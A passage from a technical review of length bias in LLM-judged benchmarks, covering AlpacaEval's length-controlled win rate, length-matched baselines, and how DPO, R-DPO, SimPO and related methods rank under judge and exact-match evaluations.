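| Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
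| Contextual's Mistral model, trained with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

Commercial models mostly gave shorter answers than the baseline, and they generally rose after the correction, while open models trained on preferences fell. Before the correction, the two small Mistral models at the bottom of the table ranked above Claude 3 Opus, an order that few people who had used all three would have agreed with.

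Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, for 38 models that appear on both. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A typical model's distance from its Arena position fell from about four places to about two. The paper describes the increase in correlation as significant, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

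Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. One takes the unweighted average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. It reached a correlation of 0.95, but truncating bad answers could raise a model's score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It reached 0.96 and was harder to game than the LC rate, but its results no longer have the properties of win rates.

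### Is length a bias or part of quality?

The correction assumes that any preference associated with length should not count. But a longer answer may contain an extra example or a necessary warning, and a judge that prefers it for that reason has made no mistake. Completeness affects both length and the judge's preference, but the regression has no measure of it, so the length coefficient absorbs part of its effect.

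Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length influences the judge mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. When they pasted three copies of GPT-4 Turbo's answer together, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers padded with loosely related details also lost, while answers written to cover the subject thoroughly won. This agrees with the earlier padding test, which GPT-4 nearly passed, and suggests that the judge does not reward length alone.

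Hu and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and technology professionals to compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Three models each answered the instructions under three prompts, one asking for brevity, one for detail, and one for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical. The raters always compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answer.

| Model and prompt | Human win rate | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
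|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, brief | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, brief | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed and logical | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, brief | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 |
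| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed and logical | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 |

The raw rate is closer to the human rate in all nine rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable and propose comparing each model's answers with baseline answers of similar length instead.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LC rate, which estimates what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal. The human raters saw answers of unequal length, so their choices include any preference they have for longer ones. But Dubois and colleagues cannot rely much on this defence, because Chatbot Arena voters also see answers of unequal length, and the paper's main evidence is that the LC rate agrees with their votes. The two results are still compatible, because a correction can improve the ranking of 38 models that write at their natural lengths and still give an inaccurate win rate for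 one model told to be very brief.

Agreement with people also doesn't settle whether their preference for longer answers is a bias. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was almost always longer, and people preferred it 70.3% of the time on the pairs chosen for an experiment on length. When new versions were generated with the lengths reversed, people preferred the answer designed to be better only 43.7% of the time. The two figures average 57.0%, so about a third of the original lead over 50% remains when length favours neither side. This looks like a strong human length bias, but the paper warns that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and that rewriting answers to a word count may have changed their quality.

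*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that a correlation between length and score can be misleading. Six LLM judges graded answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers to the same question scored higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one model family wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, and both had an average score of about 0.87. Longer answers to the same question covered more of the criteria, while the difference in length between the families was mostly a matter of style.

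AlpacaEval's judge has no list of criteria, so style may well influence it more. But the LC coefficient also comes from comparing individual answers, and it could reflect completeness in the same way. The correction would then take too much off the win rates of models whose longer answers really are more complete.

Some researchers read the correction more confidently. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats a model's drop under length control as a measure of how far its score depended on length rather than quality. In support, it cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought over the SFT model. The experiment is good evidence that length can account for much of an apparent gain, but it does not establish that a given model's five-point drop is entirely due to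 length bias.

Dubois and colleagues did not discuss this objection in the first version of their paper. In a later version, they concede that the LC rate rests on a "simplifying assumption", that one wants to compare the model and the baseline as if their answers were equally long. They reply that the better correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests a step in the right direction. The assumption is often reasonable for comparing training methods, since a researcher wants to know whether a method taught the model anything besides writing longer answers. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their natural length, so the raw rate may be more relevant to that choice.

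### The shape of the length term

Even if length is entirely a bias, the formula could model it poorly. It gives each model a single length coefficient for all 805 instructions, although extra detail is more welcome in a travel plan than in an answer to a yes-or-no question. It also assumes that the effect of length always runs in the same direction, so it cannot represent answers that improve with length up to a point and then become tedious.

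An experiment by Hu and colleagues tests this, though they designed it for another purpose. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the instructions in five length ranges, with averages from 146 to 913 words. If length were pure bias and the correction perfect, all five LC rates would be close to 50%. From the shortest range to the longest, the rates were 43.8%, 47.4%, 51.0%, 54.3% and 36.2%. They vary much less than the raw rates, which ran from 20.7% to 71.2%, but the highest and lowest still differ by 18 points, even though the same model wrote all the answers.

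The rise over the first four ranges could mean that the fuller answers were better. The fall between the last two is harder to explain by quality, because the raw rate dropped by only about four points there. One likely reason is that the baseline answers averaged 364 words, so a model that writes over 800 words every time almost never matches their length, and the regression has to extrapolate to equal lengths from data that barely include them. The length term is also nearly the same for every instruction, which makes it hard to separate from the model term.

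A benchmark can set a length penalty in advance instead of fitting a coefficient. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical answers, deducts points at a fixed rate of about 0.03 per thousand characters beyond 2,000. The rule is transparent and the same for everyone, but someone has to choose the rate. *MDIA* (2026) tested a medical question-answering system on that benchmark and found that the system's answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out required points. Answers between 2,000 and 3,000 characters averaged 0.68.

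Regression has nevertheless remained popular. Li and colleagues extended it in Arena-Hard's style control, which adjusts for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its ordinary Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, while its style-controlled score fell from 41.7 to 39.8. Arena-Hard's second version has a built-in length correction, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses to compare ways of training a model to write shorter answers. These corrections, like AlpacaEval's, change only how the judge's verdicts are combined.

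### From 38 chatbots to variants of one model

Papers defending the LC rate most often quote its correlation of 0.98, but this is weaker evidence about DPO variants than it seems. The 38 models ranged from weak open models to GPT-4 Turbo, and a metric can rank such a wide range well while failing to separate closely ranked models. A metric that sorted the 38 models correctly into six bands of six, with two left over, but ordered the models within each band at random would still have an expected rank correlation of about 0.98. DPO variants trained from one SFT model would often fall within a single band.

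Li and colleagues raise the same problem for checkpoints from a single training run. They note that MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of model pairs. On their 20 leading models, the LC rate's correlation was 0.92. It fell to 0.88 when they compared it with style-adjusted Arena votes on hard prompts. MT-Bench, which has no length correction, reached 0.91 on the same comparison. Part of this may be because AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple.

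Other checks also gave correlations below 0.98. *WildBench* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark built from real users' requests, compared several metrics with Arena ratings on hard English prompts. Over 14 models, the LC rate had a rank correlation of 0.92 and the raw win rate 0.96, so the correction slightly weakened the agreement with Arena. Among the six strongest models, though, LC rates followed the ratings a little more closely than raw rates did. Neither difference means much with so few models.

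Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, reported a far lower correlation of 0.30 for the LC rate over ten highly rated models. They work for SambaNova, an AI company, and were presenting their own benchmark, which scored 0.92. The 0.30 looks too low, because *WildBench* lists LC rates and Arena ratings for six of the same ten models, and these give a correlation of 0.89. The two papers' Arena ratings come from different dates and prompts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

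The correlation found in the original validation also may not hold for different setups or newer models. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, for example, replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and includes none of the leading models released in 2026.

Researchers nevertheless use LC rates for exactly the comparisons that the 38 models leave untested. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) split more than ten DPO variants into seven components, trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different combinations, and relied on AlpacaEval 2 to decide which components helped. Their final method raised the model's LC rate from 22.9% to 51.7%. Taken at face value, this result means that an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 Turbo and beat Claude 3 Opus, which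 scores about 40%.

*WildBench* questions a similar result. A Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO had an LC win rate of 44.7%, against 34.4% for the much larger Llama-3-70B, but both *WildBench* and Arena-Hard ranked the larger model higher. *WildBench* attributes the disagreement to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its way of prompting the judge. Length bias is an unlikely explanation, because the SimPO model led by 7.3 points on the raw win rate and by 10.3 points after the correction.

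## Tülu 2 before and after DPO: how much of the gain is length

The LC win rate uses a regression to estimate what would happen if two answers were equally long. In a 2024 study published at EMNLP in November 2025, Hu and colleagues took a more direct approach. They compared each answer from the Tülu 2 family of models, before and after DPO, with a baseline answer of roughly the same length. DPO's gain shrank, but most of it remained. How to interpret this depends partly on why DPO lengthens answers.

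### Why preference training lengthens answers

The simplest reason is that preferred answers in preference data are generally longer than rejected ones, as Hu and colleagues found in 14 public datasets. The imbalance is often modest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (human comparisons of answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack Exchange (posts with more or fewer upvotes), and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic conversations).

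Singhal and colleagues worked mainly with the older method, PPO with a separate reward model. On WebGPT, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 and raised the reward. To see how much of the rise came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Within buckets, only 2% of the rise remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The 2% figure is unreliable because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model lengthened answers much less, and 15% of its rise remained.

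Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting models to the SFT models in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO had reached 58%, 58% and 63%. One control suggests that the judges did not reward length alone. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's on WebGPT and RLCD, but they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed the answers in other ways too, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model kept the model from padding with repetition and led it towards more descriptive text.

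DPO lengthened answers on the same datasets too, by 64% on WebGPT, 22% on Stack Exchange and 15% on RLCD. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\,g(y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i | x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i | x, y_{<i})}$$

If training makes every token 1% more probable, $g$ rises by about 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and by about 2 for one of 200. Meng and colleagues point out that longer answers also produce larger updates, so they can dominate training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced LD-DPO, offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length in this way. The sum favours long answers when the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, but not by itself, since it also magnifies the push against long rejected answers.

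Even so, the training data doesn't fully explain how long DPO's answers become. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH dialogues and on TL;DR summaries. The preferred answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as either. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the models' own answers.

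Park and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting its reward outside the range of its training data. Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. When a model writes an answer itself, the average log-ratio at each token cannot be negative, so each extra token tends to add to the sum even if the model does not favor longer answers. The doubling in answer length is better evidence of the problem than the correlation.

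### How R-DPO and SimPO change the incentive

R-DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed, adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, a value used for dialogue, and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training, $g$ is zero for both answers, so the expression inside the logistic function equals 1 and the function returns 0.73. The pair's gradient then has a weight of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, compared with 0.5 under DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

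The penalty shortened answers considerably without significantly changing the win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to pick longer answers. Park and colleagues also compared runs with the same average answer length. Some combined a length penalty with a small $\beta$, which lets the model move far from its starting point, while others kept answers short with a large $\beta$ alone. The runs with the penalty had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. DPO can therefore raise GPT-4 win rates through something other than length, at least in a small model on 256 prompts per dataset.

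SimPO has no reference model, and without one the summed log-probability has the opposite problem. Every token adds a negative number, so a long answer starts with a lower score than a short one. When the preferred answer is longer, the model has to inflate the probability of long text to put it ahead. SimPO avoids this by dividing by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y | x)}{|y|}$$

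Here $a(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. If a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer both average −0.5, their log-probabilities sum to −50 and −100, but $a(y)$ is the same for both. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length in their Mistral-Base setup, answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and the raw win rate fell from 20.8% to 13.2%, because the model produced long, repetitive text.

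The division removes one incentive to write at length, but it doesn't charge for length as R-DPO does. The average answer lengths that Meng and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval 2, in characters, reflect the difference:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,335 | 1,868 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,529 | 1,795 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 1,784 | 2,193 |
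| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,854 | 1,825 |

DPO made answers about 50% longer for the two models that started out brief, and hardly changed answer length for the two that already wrote at length. R-DPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's in every setup. SimPO's were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four setups.

Meng and colleagues say SimPO shows "minimal exploitation" of length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. But in the Mistral-Instruct setup, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. The comparison is also not a good test, because the correction tends to raise the score of any model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's, and SimPO's were shorter in the other three setups.

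### Desirability, information mass and AdapAlpaca

Hu and colleagues put their view that length matters mainly through information into a formula. They write the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as judge $e$ sees it, as

$$Q_e(z | x) \propto D_e(z | x) + H_e(z | x)$$

The term $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but by definition not on length. The term $H$ is information mass, which grows with length. It is measured as conditional entropy, roughly how much information the answer adds beyond the instruction.

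To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers with entropy close to that of its normal answers. These lost heavily to the normal ones. Asking for more detail raised both entropy and win rate. The experiments are good evidence that desirability and entropy both affect the judge's verdicts, but they don't establish that the two effects add up or that desirability is independent of length. Hu and colleagues themselves attribute the poor results of very long answers to a decline in desirability.

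Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares answers in the same length range instead of relying on the formula. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to write five baseline answers, one each of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The benchmark pairs a tested model's answer with the baseline answer from the same range, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the pair as usual.

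### The Tülu 2 results

Tülu 2 suits a before-and-after test because its developers released each size of the model both before and after DPO. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 326,000 examples, then trained them with DPO for three epochs on UltraFeedback. They reported that DPO raised the 7B model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 73.9% to 85.1% on the first version of AlpacaEval. When Hu and colleagues tested the same model against GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger opponent, its win rate rose from 3.6% to 8.3%.

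| Size | Win rate, ordinary baseline | Gain | Win rate, matched baseline | Gain | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13B | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70B | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 | 84% |

DPO lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%, to around 275 words. The ordinary baseline answers are still much longer, averaging 364 words, so all six models did better against length-matched answers. On the ordinary test, the extra length mainly reduced the DPO models' disadvantage against GPT-4 Turbo rather than giving them an advantage.

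Between two-thirds and five-sixths of DPO's gain in points remains at matched length. Matching length removes about 1.4 or 1.5 points at each model size, so the remaining share is higher for larger models only because their total gain is larger.

However, percentage points may not be the best unit, because the models start from a higher win rate on the matched test. DPO multiplied the 7B model's win rate by 2.3 on the ordinary test but by only 1.5 on the matched one. On the log-odds scale, which the LC regression uses, 53% of the gain remains at 7B, 56% at 13B and 67% at 70B. Length looks considerably more important on this scale, but the experiment provides no basis for choosing one scale over the other.

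In Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval runs, win rates in this range had standard errors of roughly 0.7 to 1.2 points, and each share in the table depends on four such rates. A difference of 1.4 points at a single size could easily be noise. A difference at all three sizes is more persuasive, although the three comparisons share the same instructions and baseline answers.

The gain that remains at matched length may not reflect quality that people would notice. The ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so DPO may also have taught Tülu 2 a tone or layout that a GPT-4 judge scores highly, and matching word counts doesn't correct for that. Ivison and colleagues found little change on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 50.4 to 50.7, and its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.3. The 70B model lost nearly 18 points on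 TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. These results suggest that DPO did little for the models' knowledge or reasoning, though they don't rule out better conversation.

### Matching compared with regression

The LC regression keeps one opponent and assumes a formula for how length affects the judge. Matching needs no formula, which is an advantage for models whose answers are rarely as long as the baseline's. But it changes the opponent and assumes that GPT-4 Turbo's answers are equally good in every length range. Hu and colleagues gave no LC rates for the Tülu models, so the two methods' estimates of DPO's gain cannot be compared directly.

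Matching also takes more work than the regression, which reuses existing baseline answers and judgments. AdapAlpaca needed 4,025 new baseline answers, about 2.1 million words in all, and anyone who wants a different baseline model has to generate another set. Each tested model needs 805 new judgments, because verdicts against the ordinary baseline no longer apply. Answers of more than 1,000 words have no baseline answer of matching length.

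The matched baselines could well differ in quality, a limitation Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to a word limit that often had little to do with the question. The best available check is the 200–400 word range, where the answers averaged 355 words, close to the ordinary baseline's 364. These answers won 47.3% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, so the word limit seems to have done little harm to their quality. The 0–200 range can't be checked this way, because its answers averaged only 146 words and lost mostly to much longer ones.

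This matters for Tülu 2, whose average before DPO was close to the 200-word boundary. An answer that grows from 190 to 210 words moves from a range where baselines average 146 words to one where they average 355, so it changes from the longer answer to much the shorter one. That would make DPO's matched gain look too small. Matching does not correct for growth within a range, such as from 210 words to 390, and this would make the gain look too large. One of Hu and colleagues' results suggests that the length effect left after matching is substantial. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its answers won only 28.4% of comparisons with matched answers by the same model. If matching had removed the whole effect of length, the win rate should have been much nearer 50%, unless the request for brevity also made the answers worse in other ways.

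On the matched pairs, human raters' win rates differed from the judge's by less than 1.2 points across three models and three prompts, compared with 2 to 5 points on ordinary AlpacaEval. This is good evidence that differences in length cause some of the disagreement between people and the judge, but the check did not include the Tülu models.

Matching also does not measure whether an answer is the right length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) argues that the length people want depends on the question, and that corrections which ignore this make reward models less accurate. Whether DPO taught Tülu 2 to add an explanation the user needed or to ramble, AdapAlpaca would compare the longer answer with a baseline answer of similar length. The needed explanation would then do little to raise the model's win rate, and the rambling would lower it less than it should.

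## One set of DPO variants, ranked by a judge and by exact-match tests

The Tülu 2 comparison measured how much one method improved one family of models. Choosing between methods requires a ranking. Two published tables rank the same nine methods on the same four starting models, but their rankings have little in common. Meng and colleagues scored the methods mainly with LLM judges in the SimPO paper, while Shunyu Liu and colleagues used six exact-match tests in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

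### The nine methods and four starting models

The nine methods are DPO, SimPO, R-DPO, KTO, IPO, ORPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. RRHF penalizes the model whenever a rejected answer has a higher average log-probability per token than the preferred one. SLiC-HF compares total log-probabilities and penalizes the model unless the preferred answer's is higher by a set margin. CPO is DPO without the reference model. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO also include ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer.

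The starting models come from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the two "Base" setups, Meng and colleagues took SFT models trained on UltraChat, a public set of 200,000 dialogues, and trained them further on UltraFeedback. For the two "Instruct" setups, they took the developers' own chat models and used each to generate five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. They used PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, to select the best and worst of the five as the training pair.

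Liu and colleagues write that they followed this setup, and they describe the same training steps. They don't say whether they repeated the training or used the models that Meng and colleagues had put online, which include all but one of the 36 combinations of method and starting model. Two oddities suggest that they used the existing models:

- RRHF nearly destroyed the Mistral-Base model's mathematics in both tables. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 28.1 to 4.8 in the SimPO paper, and its score on the harder MATH test fell from 9.2 to 1.7 in the survey.
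- ORPO on Mistral-Base is the one combination missing from the online collection. The SimPO paper states that ORPO started from the same SFT models as the other methods, but the published score for this combination belongs to mistral-orpo-beta, a model that another group released. In the survey, ORPO's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, is 28.4 on Mistral-Base, while the other eight methods score between 8.0 and 12.9. ORPO has no such lead on Llama-3-Base.

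The RRHF failure doesn't prove that the survey reused the models, because repeating the same training could also have reproduced it. If the survey did reuse them, both tables cover the same models, and any disagreement between the tables comes from the evaluation alone.

### Two rankings with little in common

The survey's six tests are IFEval, MATH, BBH and MUSR (multistep reasoning), GPQA (science questions) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). In the table below, the first number is the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the second is the average over the six tests. The last row gives the rank correlation between the two across the nine methods, excluding the SFT model.

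| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 / 25.4 | 17.1 / 34.9 | 6.2 / 31.9 | 26.0 / 38.6 |
| RRHF | 11.6 / 25.2 | 25.3 / 33.3 | 10.8 / 31.7 | 31.3 / 38.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 27.5 | 24.1 / 33.6 | 12.1 / 35.1 | 26.9 / 37.4 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 26.8 | 26.8 / 34.2 | 18.2 / 33.9 | 40.3 / 38.2 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 26.5 | 20.3 / 34.0 | 14.4 / 34.4 | 35.6 / 38.2 |
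| CPO | 9.8 / 26.4 | 23.8 / 33.1 | 12.3 / 32.9 | 28.9 / 38.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 28.6 | 24.5 / 34.0 | 14.2 / 34.8 | 33.1 / 37.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 31.6 | 24.5 / 32.6 | 12.2 / 34.5 | 28.5 / 37.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 26.0 | 27.3 / 34.2 | 17.6 / 34.4 | 41.1 / 38.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 26.4 | 32.1 / 33.7 | 22.0 / 34.7 | 44.7 / 37.8 |
| Rank correlation | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

SimPO has the highest LC win rate on all four starting models, by 3.6 to 4.8 points, but on the exact-match tests it ranks joint sixth, fifth, third and sixth. With only nine methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before it differs clearly from zero. The results on these four models are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one between the two rankings, but they rule out close agreement.

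One of the four correlations is either 0.09 or 0.31, depending on which version of the results is right. The SimPO paper gives two sets of Llama-3-Base win rates for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, with the same numbers assigned to different methods. The table uses the appendix version, which gives 0.09, because it fits the answer lengths better. CPO's answers are longer than the baseline's, and in this version length correction lowers CPO's win rate, as one would expect.

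Judge win rates and exact-match scores also lead to different conclusions about whether training helped. On Mistral-Instruct, all nine methods raised the LC win rate, and SimPO nearly doubled it, but all nine lowered the exact-match average, from 34.9 to between 32.6 and 34.2. On Llama-3-Instruct, the exact-match averages ranged from 37.3 to 38.7, compared with 38.6 for the SFT model. Only the Base models usually improved on both kinds of evaluation, with every method except RRHF raising their exact-match average.

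ORPO has the highest average on Mistral-Base, at 31.6 against SimPO's 26.4, but on Llama-3-Base its 34.5 is fourth, behind SLiC-HF (35.1), KTO (34.8) and SimPO (34.7). Liu and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write in their survey that ORPO consistently has the highest average on the Base models. Its lead on Mistral-Base depends mostly on IFEval. Without that test, ORPO would average 32.2 and KTO 31.8. The Mistral-Base ORPO model may also have been trained differently from the others, so its result is a poor reason to choose ORPO.

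### What the length correction changes

SimPO comes first in raw win rate as well as LC win rate on every starting model, so its lead does not depend on the length correction. Other methods do change places. These are the ones that move by at least two:

| Starting model | Method | Average length (characters) | Place by raw win rate | Place by LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | RRHF | 1,630 | 5th | 7th |
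| Mistral-Base | KTO | 1,144 | 7th | 5th |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO | 3,245 | 2nd | 8th |
| Mistral-Instruct | ORPO | 2,022 | joint 3rd | joint 5th |
| Mistral-Instruct | R-DPO | 1,784 | 7th | 2nd |
| Mistral-Instruct | KTO | 1,901 | 8th | joint 5th |
| Llama-3-Instruct | CPO | 2,166 | 5th | 7th |

CPO on Mistral-Instruct is the clearest case. Its answers are 79% longer than DPO's, and the length correction lowers its win rate from 28.8% to 23.8%. R-DPO's rise from seventh to second is less meaningful, because only 0.4 points separate third place from seventh in the raw ranking.

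CPO also beats SimPO on Arena-Hard from the same starting model, by 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may favor CPO's longer answers, since it had no length penalty. This is plausible, but length may also have inflated SimPO's raw lead over DPO, because SimPO's AlpacaEval answers on Mistral-Instruct are 21% longer than DPO's. The lead mostly disappears on MT-Bench, where SimPO and DPO have the same score to one decimal place on all four starting models when GPT-4 is the judge.

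Correcting for length brings the judge's ranking somewhat closer to the exact-match ranking. The raw win rate's rank correlations with the exact-match average are −0.28, −0.44, −0.01 and 0.29, in the order of the main table's columns. The LC win rate has higher correlations in the first three columns and a slightly lower one in the fourth. This is weak evidence that the correction removes something unrelated to ability, and most of the disagreement remains.

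Meng and colleagues later retrained the Llama-3-Instruct models on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM. In these runs, SimPO ranked above DPO only after the correction for length. Both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% on the LC rate because its answers were shorter, averaging 1,777 characters to DPO's 2,000. The better training pairs raised DPO's LC rate by 7.9 points, more than switching from DPO to SimPO had with the original pairs.

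### How much of the ranking is sampling error

A different set of 805 instructions would have given somewhat different win rates. If the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, a win rate $p$ over $n$ instructions would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 805 instructions and a win rate near 50%, this is about 1.8 points. At 25% it is 1.5.

AlpacaEval 2 does a little better because it averages the judge's probabilities. If the software instead drew a yes or no with that probability, $q$, on each instruction, the variance of the verdicts would split into two parts:

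$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big]$$

The second part is noise from turning a probability such as 0.7 into a win or a loss. Averaging $q$ itself removes this noise and leaves the variation between instructions. With yes-or-no verdicts, DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, which has a raw win rate of 37.9%, would have a standard error of 1.7 points; Meng and colleagues report 1.4.

Pairing helps when one compares two methods. Both answer the same instructions and face the same baseline answers, so an instruction that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The standard error of the difference between methods $A$ and $B$ is

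$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their separate standard errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on individual instructions. If both errors are 1.4 points and $\rho$ is zero, the difference has a standard error of 2.0, and a gap needs to be about 3.9 points to be clear at the usual 95% level. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 and a gap of about 2.7 points is enough.

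SimPO's raw lead over the next-best method is 8.0 points on Mistral-Base, 6.0 on Mistral-Instruct, 4.8 on Llama-3-Base and 2.6 on Llama-3-Instruct. The first three leads are larger than sampling error would explain, even if pairing did not reduce that error. The fourth is slightly too small to rule out sampling error, even with $\rho$ at 0.5. Most differences lower in the ranking are too small to interpret. DPO and R-DPO differ by at most 1.1 points, and on Mistral-Instruct six of the nine methods are within 1.3 points of one another.

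The uncertainty of LC rates is harder to estimate. Zhao and colleagues, who trained their own versions of several of these methods, report standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points for LC rates and about 1.5 for raw ones. The LC errors may be too low, because a regression's predictions vary less between instructions than the judge's verdicts do, even when the regression's coefficients are uncertain. If LC rates were as noisy as raw ones and pairing did not reduce the noise, SimPO's LC lead would still be clear on three starting models, with Llama-3-Instruct again the exception.

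These figures don't account for variation in training. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers ranked by ArmoRM, much as in the later SimPO runs. Their ORPO model had an LC rate of 22.9%, no better than the model it started from, whereas Meng and colleagues reported 38.1% for ORPO. For DPO, Zhao and colleagues got 38.0% and Meng and colleagues got 48.2%. Both groups ranked SimPO first and DPO second, which gives some support to the top of the ranking, but their results for the same method differed by 10 or 15 points, far more than the sampling error.

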